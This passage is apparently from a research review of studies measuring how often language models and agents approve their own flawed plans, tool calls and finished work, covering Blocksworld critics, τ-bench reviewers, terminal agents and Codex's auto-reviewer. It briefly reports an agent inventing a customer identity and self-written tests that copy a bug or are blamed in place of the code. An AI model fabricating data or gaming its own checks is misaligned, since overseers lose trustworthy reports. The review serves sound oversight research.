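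Many of these checks are unnecessary. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) blocked the word "Wait" wherever a model gave it a low probability. Solutions became 8% to 19% shorter with nearly the same accuracy. But when Long and colleagues interrupted every recheck they detected, average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points, so some of the checks were useful.

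*ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined checks that explicitly corrected an earlier step. The share of correct steps rose from 64% before the correction to 84% after it, so corrections in the middle of the reasoning can work. The figures cover only checks that led to a change, so they don't measure how many errors the models missed. Kang and colleagues' method misses any correction that comes before the first candidate answer.

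### Confirming right answers and wrong ones

All this confirmation could be harmless, because most checks should confirm the first answer if it is usually right. For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 problems right at first and re-examines every answer four times. Even if it fixes half of its ten errors, only 5 of the 400 reflections, or 1.25%, are corrective.

A better measure starts from the wrong first answers. The accuracy figures from Kang and colleagues allow a rough estimate:

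net share repaired = (final accuracy − first-answer accuracy) ÷ (100% − first-answer accuracy).

The share is net of right answers that the model changes to wrong ones. In the table, MATH500 is the easiest set, and AIME 2025 comes from a hard competition.

| Model | Problem set | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | MATH500 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 67% |
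| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Olympiad Bench | 78.4% | 82.6% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | AIME 2025 | 85.8% | 86.2% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH500 | 90.9% | 93.9% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Olympiad Bench | 67.7% | 73.5% | 18% |
| gpt-oss-20b | AIME 2025 | 74.5% | 77.0% | 10% |

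The harmless explanation therefore works fairly well for easy problems and badly for hard ones. Even the figures for easy problems may overstate how often models repair their errors, because if the marking model misread a right first answer as wrong, the solution would look like a successful repair. Only 4.8% of DeepSeek-R1-0528's first answers on MATH500 were wrong, which is less than the marking method's 6% error rate.

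The models also checked less where they made more errors. DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 6.3 candidate answers per problem on MATH500 and 3.0 on AIME 2025. On AIME 2025, a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, got 33.1% of its first answers and 34.3% of its final answers right, so it must often have confirmed wrong answers.

The 85% to 95% figure from Long and colleagues does not separate rechecks of correct results from rechecks that missed a mistake, because their confirmatory group includes any recheck that finds no error.

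*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports how three older models judged their own incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems in a separate review, without being told who had written them. DeepSeek-Chat accepted 13 of 30 (43%), GPT-3.5 31 of 168 (18%) and Claude 3 Haiku 133 of 148 (90%). Li did not include correct solutions, so GPT-3.5 may have been a good checker or may have rejected most solutions, right or wrong. When asked to correct its errors instead of judging them, Claude 3 Haiku repaired 29%, although it had identified only 10%. It apparently solved some problems afresh without recognising what had been wrong.

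Training on corrections may not be enough to improve this kind of checking. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on sets of solutions, varying the proportion that contained a successful correction from 0% to 100%. The chance of moving from a wrong candidate answer to a right one stayed between about 4% and 6% throughout. Tsui's much larger gain came from inserted errors, and even the solutions without corrections in Kang and colleagues' sets contained plenty of checking. Training may therefore teach a model to stop and re-examine its work without making it much better at finding the mistakes it naturally makes.

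### From mathematics to tool calls

The experiment's layout carries over most directly to agents, because an agent's reasoning and its proposed tool call both sit in its own turn, as the inserted errors did. Khullar and colleagues found a related leniency when models judged their own patches. An agent may leave a false statement about a folder unchallenged in its own reasoning, even if it would question the same statement in a user's message. This is an inference, since Chen, Su and colleagues leave planning and code debugging to future work.

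Mathematics problems also contain everything needed to verify the answer, which agents often lack. For example, an agent's conversation may not reveal that "old_test_env" contains a junction. Rereading its own reasoning would not uncover the junction, but adding "Wait" could prompt the agent to inspect the folder again. Agents can get new evidence from tools, which the models in these mathematics tests could not do.

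A reasoning model can also change its answer many times before it commits to one, whereas an agent's correction may come after the software has deleted the files.

Work outside mathematics suggests that explicit rules do not solve the problem. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write trick questions that met fixed requirements, such as not copying a published question. When a question failed, the model explained why and tried again. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, but 85% of the questions that failed on the second attempt broke the same kind of rule as before. The failures had already been identified for these models, whereas an agent reviewing its own call has no such signal. Model judges scored the questions and agreed only moderately with human reviewers, so the exact rates are uncertain.

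None of the confirmation rates transfer to tool calls because, like approval rates, they depend on how often the first attempt is right. If half of an agent's calls on an unfamiliar system are flawed, a confirmation rate of 90% means that it approves at least 80% of the flawed ones.

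## How often models approve their own flawed plans in planning problems

Planning problems resemble an agent's work more than mathematics does, because the answer is a sequence of actions and each action depends on the earlier ones. For some of these problems, software can determine exactly which plans work, so researchers can calculate both the false-approval rate and the false-rejection rate of a model that reviews its own plans.

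### Plans that software can check exactly

Blocksworld is a planning problem about moving blocks with one hand. The hand must be empty to pick up a block from the table or unstack it from another block, and the block it takes must have nothing on top. The hand can then put the block on the table or stack it on another block with nothing on top.

Suppose block C sits on block A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A model proposes six actions:

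| Step | Action | Allowed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Yes | The hand holds C |
| 2 | Put C on the table | Yes | All three blocks are on the table |
| 3 | Pick up A | Yes | The hand holds A |
| 4 | Stack A on B | Yes | A is on B |
| 5 | Pick up B | No, A is on top of it | The plan fails |
| 6 | Stack B on C | Not reached | |

The same six actions work in a different order: move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

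A program called VAL checks plans by simulating them. It starts from the initial arrangement, tests each action's preconditions (the conditions that must hold before the action is possible) and updates the arrangement after each action. A plan is valid if every action is possible and the final arrangement meets the goal. VAL needs the complete rules in a formal language called PDDL, and few real commands have such complete rules.

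### GPT-4 as planner and critic

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 wrote a plan for each problem, then judged whether the plan was valid in response to a separate prompt. If it rejected the plan, it wrote a new one using its own feedback. The loop stopped at the first approval or after 15 rounds, and the plan validator VAL then checked the last plan.

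The last plan was valid for 55 problems and invalid for 45. GPT-4, as the critic, was close to a rubber stamp. It had approved 54 of the 55 valid plans and 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so its false-rejection rate was 2% and its false-approval rate was 84%.

The leniency that Khullar and colleagues found cannot explain this result, because the critic received the plan in a new prompt rather than in its own turn.

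GPT-4 still solved more problems with the review loop (55) than with a single attempt and no review (40). Valmeekam and colleagues point out that the extra attempts may account for some of this gain. When VAL replaced GPT-4 as the critic, the planner solved 88.

### How an approve-or-retry loop selects its errors

The 84% covers only the last plan for each problem. The loop ends when the critic approves a plan, and a rejected plan is left out of the count if another attempt follows. Most last plans are therefore approved ones, unless the critic is so strict that many problems run out of rounds.

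The loop took 3.48 rounds per problem on average, so GPT-4 carried out about 348 reviews. It approved 92 plans, of which 54 were valid and 38 invalid. By this rough calculation from the published tables, which does not appear in the paper, GPT-4 approved about 26% of the plans it reviewed and rejected the rest, so it was not rubber-stamping them.

The false-approval rate per review is uncertain because VAL did not check the roughly 248 plans that GPT-4 rejected along the way. If all of those were invalid, GPT-4 reviewed about 293 invalid plans and approved 38 of them, or 13%. The rate would be higher if some were valid, up to 84% if all were. It is probably much nearer 13%, since GPT-4 solved only 40% of the problems at the first attempt.

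Even a rate of 13% can do a lot of damage in a loop. If a critic approves a share *f* of flawed plans, and a planner gives it *n* flawed plans in a row, then

chance of at least one false approval = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With *f* at 13% and *n* at 15, the chance is 88%. The formula assumes the reviews are independent, which they are not if the planner keeps repeating a plan that the critic recognises as wrong. But it shows how a fairly strict critic can approve a flawed plan for most of the problems its planner cannot solve.

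Developers care about the outcome of the whole loop as well as the rate per review. GPT-4 approved 92 of its plans, of which 38 (41%) were invalid. Without review, 60% of its plans would have been invalid.

### The same critic on a fixed set of plans

Using a fixed set of plans avoids the selection effect, because every plan counts whether or not the critic approves it. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 review 500 plans for Blocksworld and 500 for Mystery Blocksworld, a version with the same logic but misleading names. For example, putting down a block is called "succumb" and holding a block is called "pain". The table shows how many plans GPT-4 approved.

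| Plans under review | Approved in Blocksworld | Approved in Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Valid plans prepared for the test | 78 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Prepared plans with an impossible action | 30 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Prepared plans that miss the goal | 2 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Random plans | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| GPT-4's own valid plans | 53 of 55 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4's own invalid plans | 17 of 45 | 0 of 97 |

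In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected 100 of 103 valid plans, or 97%. GPT-4 had written only three of those 103 plans, so the result is weak evidence about self-review, but it does show that GPT-4 could hardly tell valid plans from invalid ones once the names changed. Its false-approval rate was only 0.5% because it rejected 495 of the 500 plans.

Self-review can also lower scores when the model rejects too many correct answers. GPT-4 solved 4 of 100 Mystery Blocksworld problems in one attempt and none when it reviewed its own plans. In a graph-colouring task, where neighbouring points must have different colours, it rejected 113 of 118 correct answers. Its score fell from 16% to 2% with self-review because it discarded correct answers and then reached the round limit with worse ones.

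The Blocksworld figures are inconsistent. In the table above, GPT-4 approved 49 of 345 invalid plans (14%). The main results list 64 (19%), but the overall accuracy printed beside that figure, 359 of 500, would imply about 117 (34%). All three rates are far below 84%, so the selection effect holds whichever is right.

GPT-4 approved its own plans somewhat more often than prepared ones. It approved 96% of its own valid plans and 78% of the prepared valid ones. Among plans with an impossible action, it approved 15 of its own 40 (38%) and 30 of the 100 prepared ones (30%). This could be self-preference, but GPT-4's own valid plans were probably for easier problems, and the gap on flawed plans is small enough to be chance.

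GPT-4 often gave a wrong explanation when it correctly rejected a plan. It rejected 25 of its 40 plans that contained an impossible action, but it never correctly identified the first impossible action and its unmet condition. Wrong explanations can mislead the planner, although the verdict seems to matter more. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 solved 74% of problems when VAL reported only that a plan was invalid and 86% when VAL also identified the first error.

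Stechly and colleagues also asked the critic to reason before giving its verdict. In Blocksworld, the false-approval rate fell to 7.6%, but the false-rejection rate rose from 15% to 24%. The loop solved 53 problems, compared with 55 when the critic wasn't asked to reason first.

### A critic that improved its own plans

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, reached a much more favourable result with models from October 2024, mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their loop resembles the earlier one:

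1. The model receives the rules, solved examples and the problem, and writes a plan.
2. A separate prompt gives the same model the problem and the plan and asks for a check. The verdict must be that the plan is correct, that it is wrong or that it misses the goal.
3. If the model approves, the loop ends. Otherwise, the software adds the plan and the critique to the planning prompt, and the model tries again, up to ten more times.

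In some runs, the model reviewed each plan five times and the majority verdict stood. The table compares the share of problems solved with no review, with self-review and with VAL as the critic.

| Problem set | No review | Self-review | VAL as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% (89.3% with voting) | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% (37.8% with voting) | 37.3% |
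| Logistics (parcel deliveries) | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Mini-Grid Hard (a robot in rooms) | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

The model's mistakes as a critic account for the difference between the last two columns, which is under 2 points for the easier deliveries and 13 points for the larger Blocksworld problems. Bohnet and colleagues found that the critic's most frequent error by far was approving flawed plans, and that it very rarely rejected correct ones.

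With voting, 10.7% of the final plans for problems with 3–5 blocks were wrong, so at most 10.7% of these problems ended with an approved flawed plan, compared with 38% of problems in the 2023 experiment.

A better model explains only part of this improvement. When Bohnet and colleagues ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with the earlier prompts, self-review raised accuracy from 18.5% to 19.2% on problems in plain English. With problems in PDDL and a critic that reasoned before its verdict, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 65.0%. The new prompts also raised accuracy from 68.0% to 89.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 42.8% to 64.2% for GPT-4o, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

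### Taking the review prompt apart

Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the critic's prompt one after another to find out what made the critic work. The full prompt includes the rules of Blocksworld, eight worked reviews and three instructions for each action in the plan: look up its preconditions, check whether they hold, then apply the action and write out the new arrangement. These instructions describe essentially the same procedure that VAL follows.

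Each row below covers 1,000 problems with 3 to 7 blocks. From the fourth row down, each prompt also lacks whatever the rows above it removed. The last column is calculated from the number of calls, assuming one planning call per round and one call per review.

| Review prompt | First plan right | Last plan right | Model calls | Rounds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, five votes | 57.1% | 84.6% | 14,000 | 2.3 |
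| Full prompt, two votes | 56.1% | 84.5% | 12,200 | 4.1 |
| Full prompt, one review | 56.2% | 79.7% | 6,300 | 3.2 |
| No worked reviews | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6,100 | 3.1 |
| No rules | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5,800 | 2.9 |
| No three-part instructions | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4,100 | 2.1 |
| No request to verify each action | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3,400 | 1.7 |

The worked reviews made almost no difference. Removing the rules lowered accuracy by 5 points, and removing the three-part instructions lowered it by another 10. The prompt in the next-to-last row still includes instructions to verify each action and not to skip any. The last prompt contains only an instruction to evaluate the plan carefully and reason step by step, and with it self-review adds just 1.4 points to the first plan's accuracy.

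Every row used the same planning prompt, and about 56% of first plans were right in each. Differences in the number of calls therefore come from the critic. The loop stops only when the critic approves a plan or the round limit is reached, so fewer calls mean the critic approved sooner. With the barest critic prompt, the loop averaged 1.7 rounds, so the critic usually approved the first or second plan.

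Those early approvals included many flawed plans. With the barest prompt, 425 of the 1,000 final plans were wrong. If the critic had rejected every plan for a problem, that problem would have used 11 rounds, 10 more than the minimum. The loop used only about 700 extra rounds in total, so this can have happened for at most about 70 problems. The critic must therefore have approved a flawed plan for at least about 355 problems. When the prompt included the rules and action-by-action instructions, only 205 final plans were wrong, so the critic approved a flawed plan for at most 205 problems.

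The voting results show that early approval is harmless when the plan is sound. With two votes, a tie counted as a rejection, so both reviews had to approve the plan, and the loop averaged 4.1 rounds. With five votes, it averaged 2.3 rounds for the same accuracy, probably because a single mistaken rejection could no longer block a good plan.

The improvement from 57.5% to 79.5% comes from both adding the rules and checking each action, since the barest prompt includes neither. Blocksworld is so widely known that a model can supply many of the rules from memory. On an unfamiliar system, leaving them out would probably lower the score by more than 5 points.

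In one of the published reviews, the critic wrote out the arrangement of blocks after every step and correctly rejected the plan because step 9 was to pick up block b2 while another block was on top of it. The critic also wrote that b2 was not on the table, although the plan had put it there at step 4. That error did not affect the verdict because the action was impossible anyway, but a similar error elsewhere could make the critic reject a valid plan or approve a flawed one.

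### Reviewing each action before it runs

The critics discussed so far judged complete plans. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) instead examined a critic that reviewed every proposed action before it was executed in a simulator. The critic was the same model as the agent, called separately with the same history. The tasks included Blocksworld, deliveries and assigning hospital patients to beds. An impossible action ended the attempt, on the reasoning that it could be unsafe in a real system.

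Across four models and 40 solvable tasks, an impossible action ended 66% of attempts with the critic and 67% without it. The critic had approved every action that reached the simulator in the attempts it reviewed, so about two-thirds of those attempts ended in a false approval. This is a rate per attempt rather than per review, since a single mistake ends an attempt.

The critic did reject some proposals. Each rejection used up one of a limited number of calls, and 15.0% of attempts ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% without the critic. No model solved more tasks with the critic. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 40% to 35% and GPT-4o-mini's from 7.5% to zero, though with so few tasks these differences could be due to chance.

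Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues attribute the failure to the critic's limited information. The critic read the same history as the agent and could not inspect the current state. The agents could inspect it, but did so before only about 7% of their actions. A critic in this position must infer the state from the same record as the agent, so it may make the same mistake.

The critic's prompt, the tasks and most of the models differed from those that Bohnet and colleagues used, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

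### Newer models

All these critics are older models. The 2026 experiment deliberately used models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and planning ability has since improved greatly. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without outside help, averaged 97% on four standard problem sets, including Mystery Blocksworld. At that rate, these sets yield few flawed plans on which to test a critic.

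Models still fail on harder problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated tasks, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-4.1 solved 20. The best conventional planning program solved 234.

Neither study had the models review their finished plans, so the false-approval rates of these newer planners are unknown. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 115 failures would make a good test if enough of them are complete but invalid plans. A reasoning model checks its work as it plans, so any flawed plan it proposes has already passed its own checks. It might therefore approve most of its flawed plans, even if it produces few of them.

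## How often agents approve their own tool calls and finished work

No published study of current models seems to report how often an agent reviews its first tool call and then runs it unchanged, with separate figures for sound and flawed calls. The experiment by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues comes closest. About two-thirds of their attempts with a critic ended in an impossible action that the critic had approved. However, that figure counts attempts rather than calls, and the models are old. More recent studies cover parts of the question, and two companies have published figures for the reviewing models in their coding agents.

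### An experiment that would give the answer

The experiment needs an environment that software can copy, such as a simulated booking system.

1. An agent works on a task until it proposes a call that would change something. The software holds the call and saves the state of the environment.
2. The same model reviews the call, in whichever layout the developer plans to use. The software records the verdict and the agent's next call.
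3. The researchers execute the original call in a copy of the environment and use written rules and the resulting state to decide whether it was sound.
4. They count how many sound calls and how many flawed calls stayed unchanged.

Only first proposals should count. If the loop retried until a proposal was approved, nearly all the final proposals would be approved, as happened with GPT-4 in Blocksworld. The researchers should also have some agents propose each call twice with no review in between, because some calls would change between runs anyway.

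Step 3 is the hardest, since most benchmarks score only the outcome of a whole task. The sample also has to be large. If 5% of calls are flawed, a sample of about 4,000 calls will include about 200 flawed ones, enough to measure a false-approval rate of 80% to within about 6 percentage points.

Researchers need both the verdict and the agent's next call because an agent can ignore a rejection. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), self-review caught more errors than any other arrangement but also rejected 35% of the correct answers, so it was not rubber-stamp approval. However, after 41% of the rejections, the model gave the same answer again. It kept 15 of the 18 correct answers that the review had wrongly rejected, and the three it changed all became wrong. Self-review did not significantly improve accuracy.

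The share of flawed calls also matters, and it may be high on hard tasks. *ToolGate* (2026) describes a rule-based check that rejected 17.6% of calls before execution on MCP-Universe, a demanding test of tool use. Nearly half of those rejections were for invented values, such as nonexistent identifiers. If every rejected call was flawed, a self-review that approved 99% of the same calls would approve at least 94% of the flawed ones.

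### Customer-service agents that review every action

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) had agents review every action before taking it. They used τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop and must follow written rules. The same model planned the next step, wrote the call or message, and reviewed it under separate instructions. If the reviewer rejected a proposal, the agent received the critique and tried again, up to three times per turn. They tested two models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, both small by current standards.

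In the shop tasks, GPT-OSS-20B reportedly intercepted 94.1% of rule-breaking calls, which would mean it wrongly approved 5.9%. The 94.1% figure is doubtful because the paper describes it as a share of proposals in one place and a share of attempts in another, and it does not fit the outcomes well. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed, with the share completed without breaking a rule in brackets.

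| Model and tasks | No review | Review | Review with the written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.7%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% (0.0%) | 20.0% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 26.0% (5.3%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (4.4%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

Review did not clearly change overall success. It may have helped GLM-4-9B follow the airline's rules, but nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's successes in the shop still involved a violation. The software executed a rejected call only after three rejections in a row, which happened in under 1.5% of the reviewed attempts. So either the reviewer approved many violations that are not counted in the 94.1%, or the audit also counted violations that the reviewer had blocked.

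The reviewer's instructions may explain part of this. Under these instructions, it must approve tools that search for data, including customer lookups, and reject tools that update the database if the customer's identity is unconfirmed. The most common violation in the shop was an invented identifier. In one attempt without review, a customer declined to give personal details, so the agent looked up a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated system accepted it.

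The first rule makes sense because an agent has to search for a customer before it can confirm who the customer is, and a reviewer might otherwise reject the search because the identity is unconfirmed. But the rule also requires the reviewer to approve the kind of call that carried the invented identity, so approving such a call isn't evidence that the agent is lenient towards its own work.

The reviewer caught some mistakes. One customer asked for a refund on a flight they said they had booked 10 hours earlier. The booking record showed an older reservation in the cheapest fare class, without insurance, but the agent still planned to refund it. The same model, acting as reviewer, rejected the refund and cited the rule against it. The agent then explained the policy and transferred the customer to a human.

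Sah and colleagues conclude that reviewers identify violations well and that agents fail to recover from a rejection. Judging the second conclusion requires a comparison with attempts that had no rejection. In attempts without a software error, agents completed 18.7% of tasks when there was a rejection and 21.3% when there was not, so their success rate was low in both cases.

Planning and review together used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent. The paper does not report how many sound tool calls the reviewer rejected.

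### Reflection that ends in "continue"

Some agents are told to reflect as they work rather than give a formal verdict. *ReFlect* (2026) reports a pilot with 60 problems from six fields. Reflection changed a Qwen model's answer in one run, from one wrong answer to another, and never changed Llama-3.3-70B's approach. On household tasks and financial questions, all of Qwen's reflections were boilerplate. The model typically wrote that there were no contradictions or unsupported assumptions and that it would continue.

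Llama's result is weak evidence of automatic approval, because 85% of its runs contained no proper reflection. Qwen made one change in 60 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of change of up to about 9%. Neither count measures how often the models wrongly approved their work, because continuing was the right decision whenever the work so far was sound.

In *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025), adding reflection barely changed the agent's score, which went from 55.76 to 55.15. The agent scored 56.36 when it reflected only at a few selected steps. Two settings with more frequent reflection scored 53.66 and 52.12, so extra reviews can lower an agent's score as well as take time.

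### Checks that an agent writes and grades itself

A coding agent can both reread and test its work. Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026), in *Vestrum*, built a system that searches for improvements to the software around a model. One of its starting points was Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5 on hard programming tasks with hidden tests. The system tried several forms of self-review and kept only those that helped.

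In one form, the agent wrote and graded its own probes (small test programs) before editing any code. It got the same results as ordinary Claude Code at 1.3 times the cost. In another, the agent checked its finished work against each requirement. This produced repeatable gains on two tasks but new failures elsewhere, at 1.9 times the cost.

According to the project's development notes, some self-graded checks didn't work because they took the expected result from the code's own formula, so they repeated its mistakes. For example, if a program should add 25% tax but adds 20%, and the agent copies the 20% into its test, the test passes. In other cases, a check failed, but the agent blamed the test instead of the code.

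The final system does block the agent's first change to a program until the agent has written a probe and stated a property that the program must keep. The whole system raised the share of hidden tests passed from 63.7% to 70.3%, but this step probably contributed little to the gain. The agent already had other instructions to write both items first, so the block never stopped an edit during development.

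Self-review can also be too strict. On questions about an agent's past activity, a reviewer that re-examined every answer rewrote 82 of 120, fixing 5 and breaking 9. On questions about long conversations, another reviewer changed 22 answers, improving 2 and making 6 worse. In three of those six, it replaced a correct answer with a statement that the answer could not be confirmed. These tests used GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are older and weaker than Sonnet 5.

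Checking intermediate results against recorded evidence worked better. One such check compared each note with its source when the agent saved the note, and it found and repaired faults in 17 of the 18 notes it examined. When Parashar and colleagues later switched off such checks in two finished systems, scores fell from 70.8 to 64.1 on tasks about discovering hidden rules and from 75.1% to 73.2% on the conversation questions. Unlike a second opinion on a finished answer, these checks compare a claim with a record, so the model does not have to recall it.

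### How well terminal agents check finished work

The most detailed evidence on current models is about finished work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, three times on each of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench 2.1, which agents solve by typing commands into a terminal.

Three judge models read the record of each run and marked where the agent first had a complete solution. They also classified the agent's next round of checks as exposing an error, exposing no error or giving no usable result. The researchers then replayed the commands up to the marked point in a fresh environment and ran the official tests to determine whether the solution was correct when the agent began checking it.

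The agents ran some check on 99.53% of their complete solutions, although their basic instructions did not ask for one. They were far from rubber-stamping their work, since the checks exposed an error in 61.43% of the wrong solutions, though almost 39% got through the first round. The checks passed 90.25% of the right solutions.

The table shows five of the ten models and the average for all ten.

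| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions detected | Right solutions passed | Passed solutions that were right | Detected errors repaired | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 92.6% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 90.4% | 54.1% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 91.5% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 91.5% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
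| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 89.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| Average of ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 90.3% | 51.5% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

The stronger models detected a smaller share of their errors, but this does not necessarily mean they are worse at checking. They solved more of the easy tasks at the first attempt, so their remaining errors were probably harder to find. They were much better at repairing errors. On average, the agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected, ranging from about 24% to 76%.

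Luo and colleagues stress that repair rates and final accuracy correlate at 0.98 across the models. Some of that correlation is expected, because every repaired solution counts towards final accuracy and a more capable model would do better on both measures.

All these checks come after execution, when the agent has already created the files or changed the settings. It can usually try again easily because the task runs in a disposable environment. An agent reviewing a deletion or an email before acting has no result to inspect and may not get a second chance. The 61.43% figure may therefore be too optimistic for this kind of review.

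### Why a pass is weak evidence

Only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were right, even though right solutions passed far more often than wrong ones. The reason is that most first solutions were wrong. If *a* is the share of solutions that are right, *c* the share of right solutions that pass and *m* the share of wrong solutions that pass, then

share of passed solutions that are right = (*a* × *c*) ÷ (*a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *m*).

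At the average rates, about 319 of 1,000 solutions are right, and 288 of these pass. The other 681 are wrong, and 263 of these pass. So 52% of the 551 solutions that pass are right, which is close to the measured average.

If an agent got 80% of its first solutions right, the same checks would pass 722 right solutions and 77 wrong ones, so 90% of its passes would be right. A pass multiplies the odds that a solution is right by about 2.3, whatever the odds were before.

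The same arithmetic applies to warnings. Luo and colleagues found that 92.65% of error signals pointed to a wrong solution, and they describe such signals as usually reliable. For the agent that is right 80% of the time, the figure would fall to about 61%, because the agent would have fewer wrong solutions to catch and more right ones to reject by mistake.

The judges counted a round of checks as a pass if any check gave the expected result and none exposed an error, so confirming that a file existed was enough, even if the agent had not looked at its contents. They counted an error as exposed whenever a command's output visibly contradicted the task, even if the agent did not notice at first. The 61.43% is therefore the share of wrong solutions for which the agent produced evidence of an error, and the agent may have recognised a smaller share.

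However, the measure covers only the first round of checks, and agents often kept working after passing a solution. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose by 29 percentage points between its first complete solutions and its final ones. Repairing errors it detected in the first round accounts for only about 19 of those points. Most of the other 10 must come from fixing wrong solutions that it did not flag in that round.

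The judge models also add some uncertainty, since their labels were fully correct 77% to 87% of the time on 20 runs that people had reviewed.

### Training an agent to check its own attempts

A common way to improve an agent is to fine-tune it on complete runs by a stronger model. Such training shows it how the stronger model checks the stronger model's own solutions, which may contain different mistakes. Luo and colleagues proposed Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (SCVD), in which the weaker model, or student, makes the first attempt:

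1. The student works on a task until it has a complete solution, right or wrong.
2. A stronger model, the teacher, takes over with the same conversation and the same files. A temporary instruction tells it to check the solution, repair any fault and check again.
3. The researchers keep the run only if the final solution passes the official tests, and they remove the temporary instruction.
4. They fine-tune the student on the whole run but train it to imitate only the teacher's part.

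The students were three Qwen3.5 models, and the teacher was GLM-5.2. For each student, both training methods used the same tasks and the same number of examples, about 7,500. The table shows the share of tasks solved on TerminalBench and on SWE-bench Verified, which was not part of the training material.

| Student | Test | Before training | Trained on the teacher's full runs | Trained with SCVD |
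|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | TerminalBench | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | TerminalBench | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | TerminalBench | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

SCVD did better than training on full runs in all six comparisons. Another test on the 9B model changed only the source of the first attempt. The student reached 33.3% when it made the attempts itself and 29.2% when the teacher made them. Attempts by the other two Qwen models gave results in between. These results varied by 4 to 5 points from run to run, so the test supports the idea but doesn't prove it.

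Better checking accounts for only part of the gain from SCVD, which on average raised the accuracy of first solutions by 5.5 points and the net improvement after the first solution by 7.2 points. The second figure combines better detection with better repair, so it does not measure how much more reliable a passing verdict became. In the study by Kang and colleagues, extra examples of corrections barely helped, which suggests that detection and repair do not always improve together.

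### Reviewers that replace permission prompts

Coding agents in everyday use provide much larger samples of real tool calls, but their reviewers run in a separate call and receive only part of the agent's context.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex approved 99.1% of the agent's requests to act outside its permitted area. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. The agent found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

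The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. If the users were right, it wrongly rejects about 0.9% of sound requests, but the 99.1% doesn't measure how it handles flawed ones. OpenAI tested those with synthetic cases, and the reviewer denied 90.3% of the ones in which an agent went beyond its task in a harmful way.

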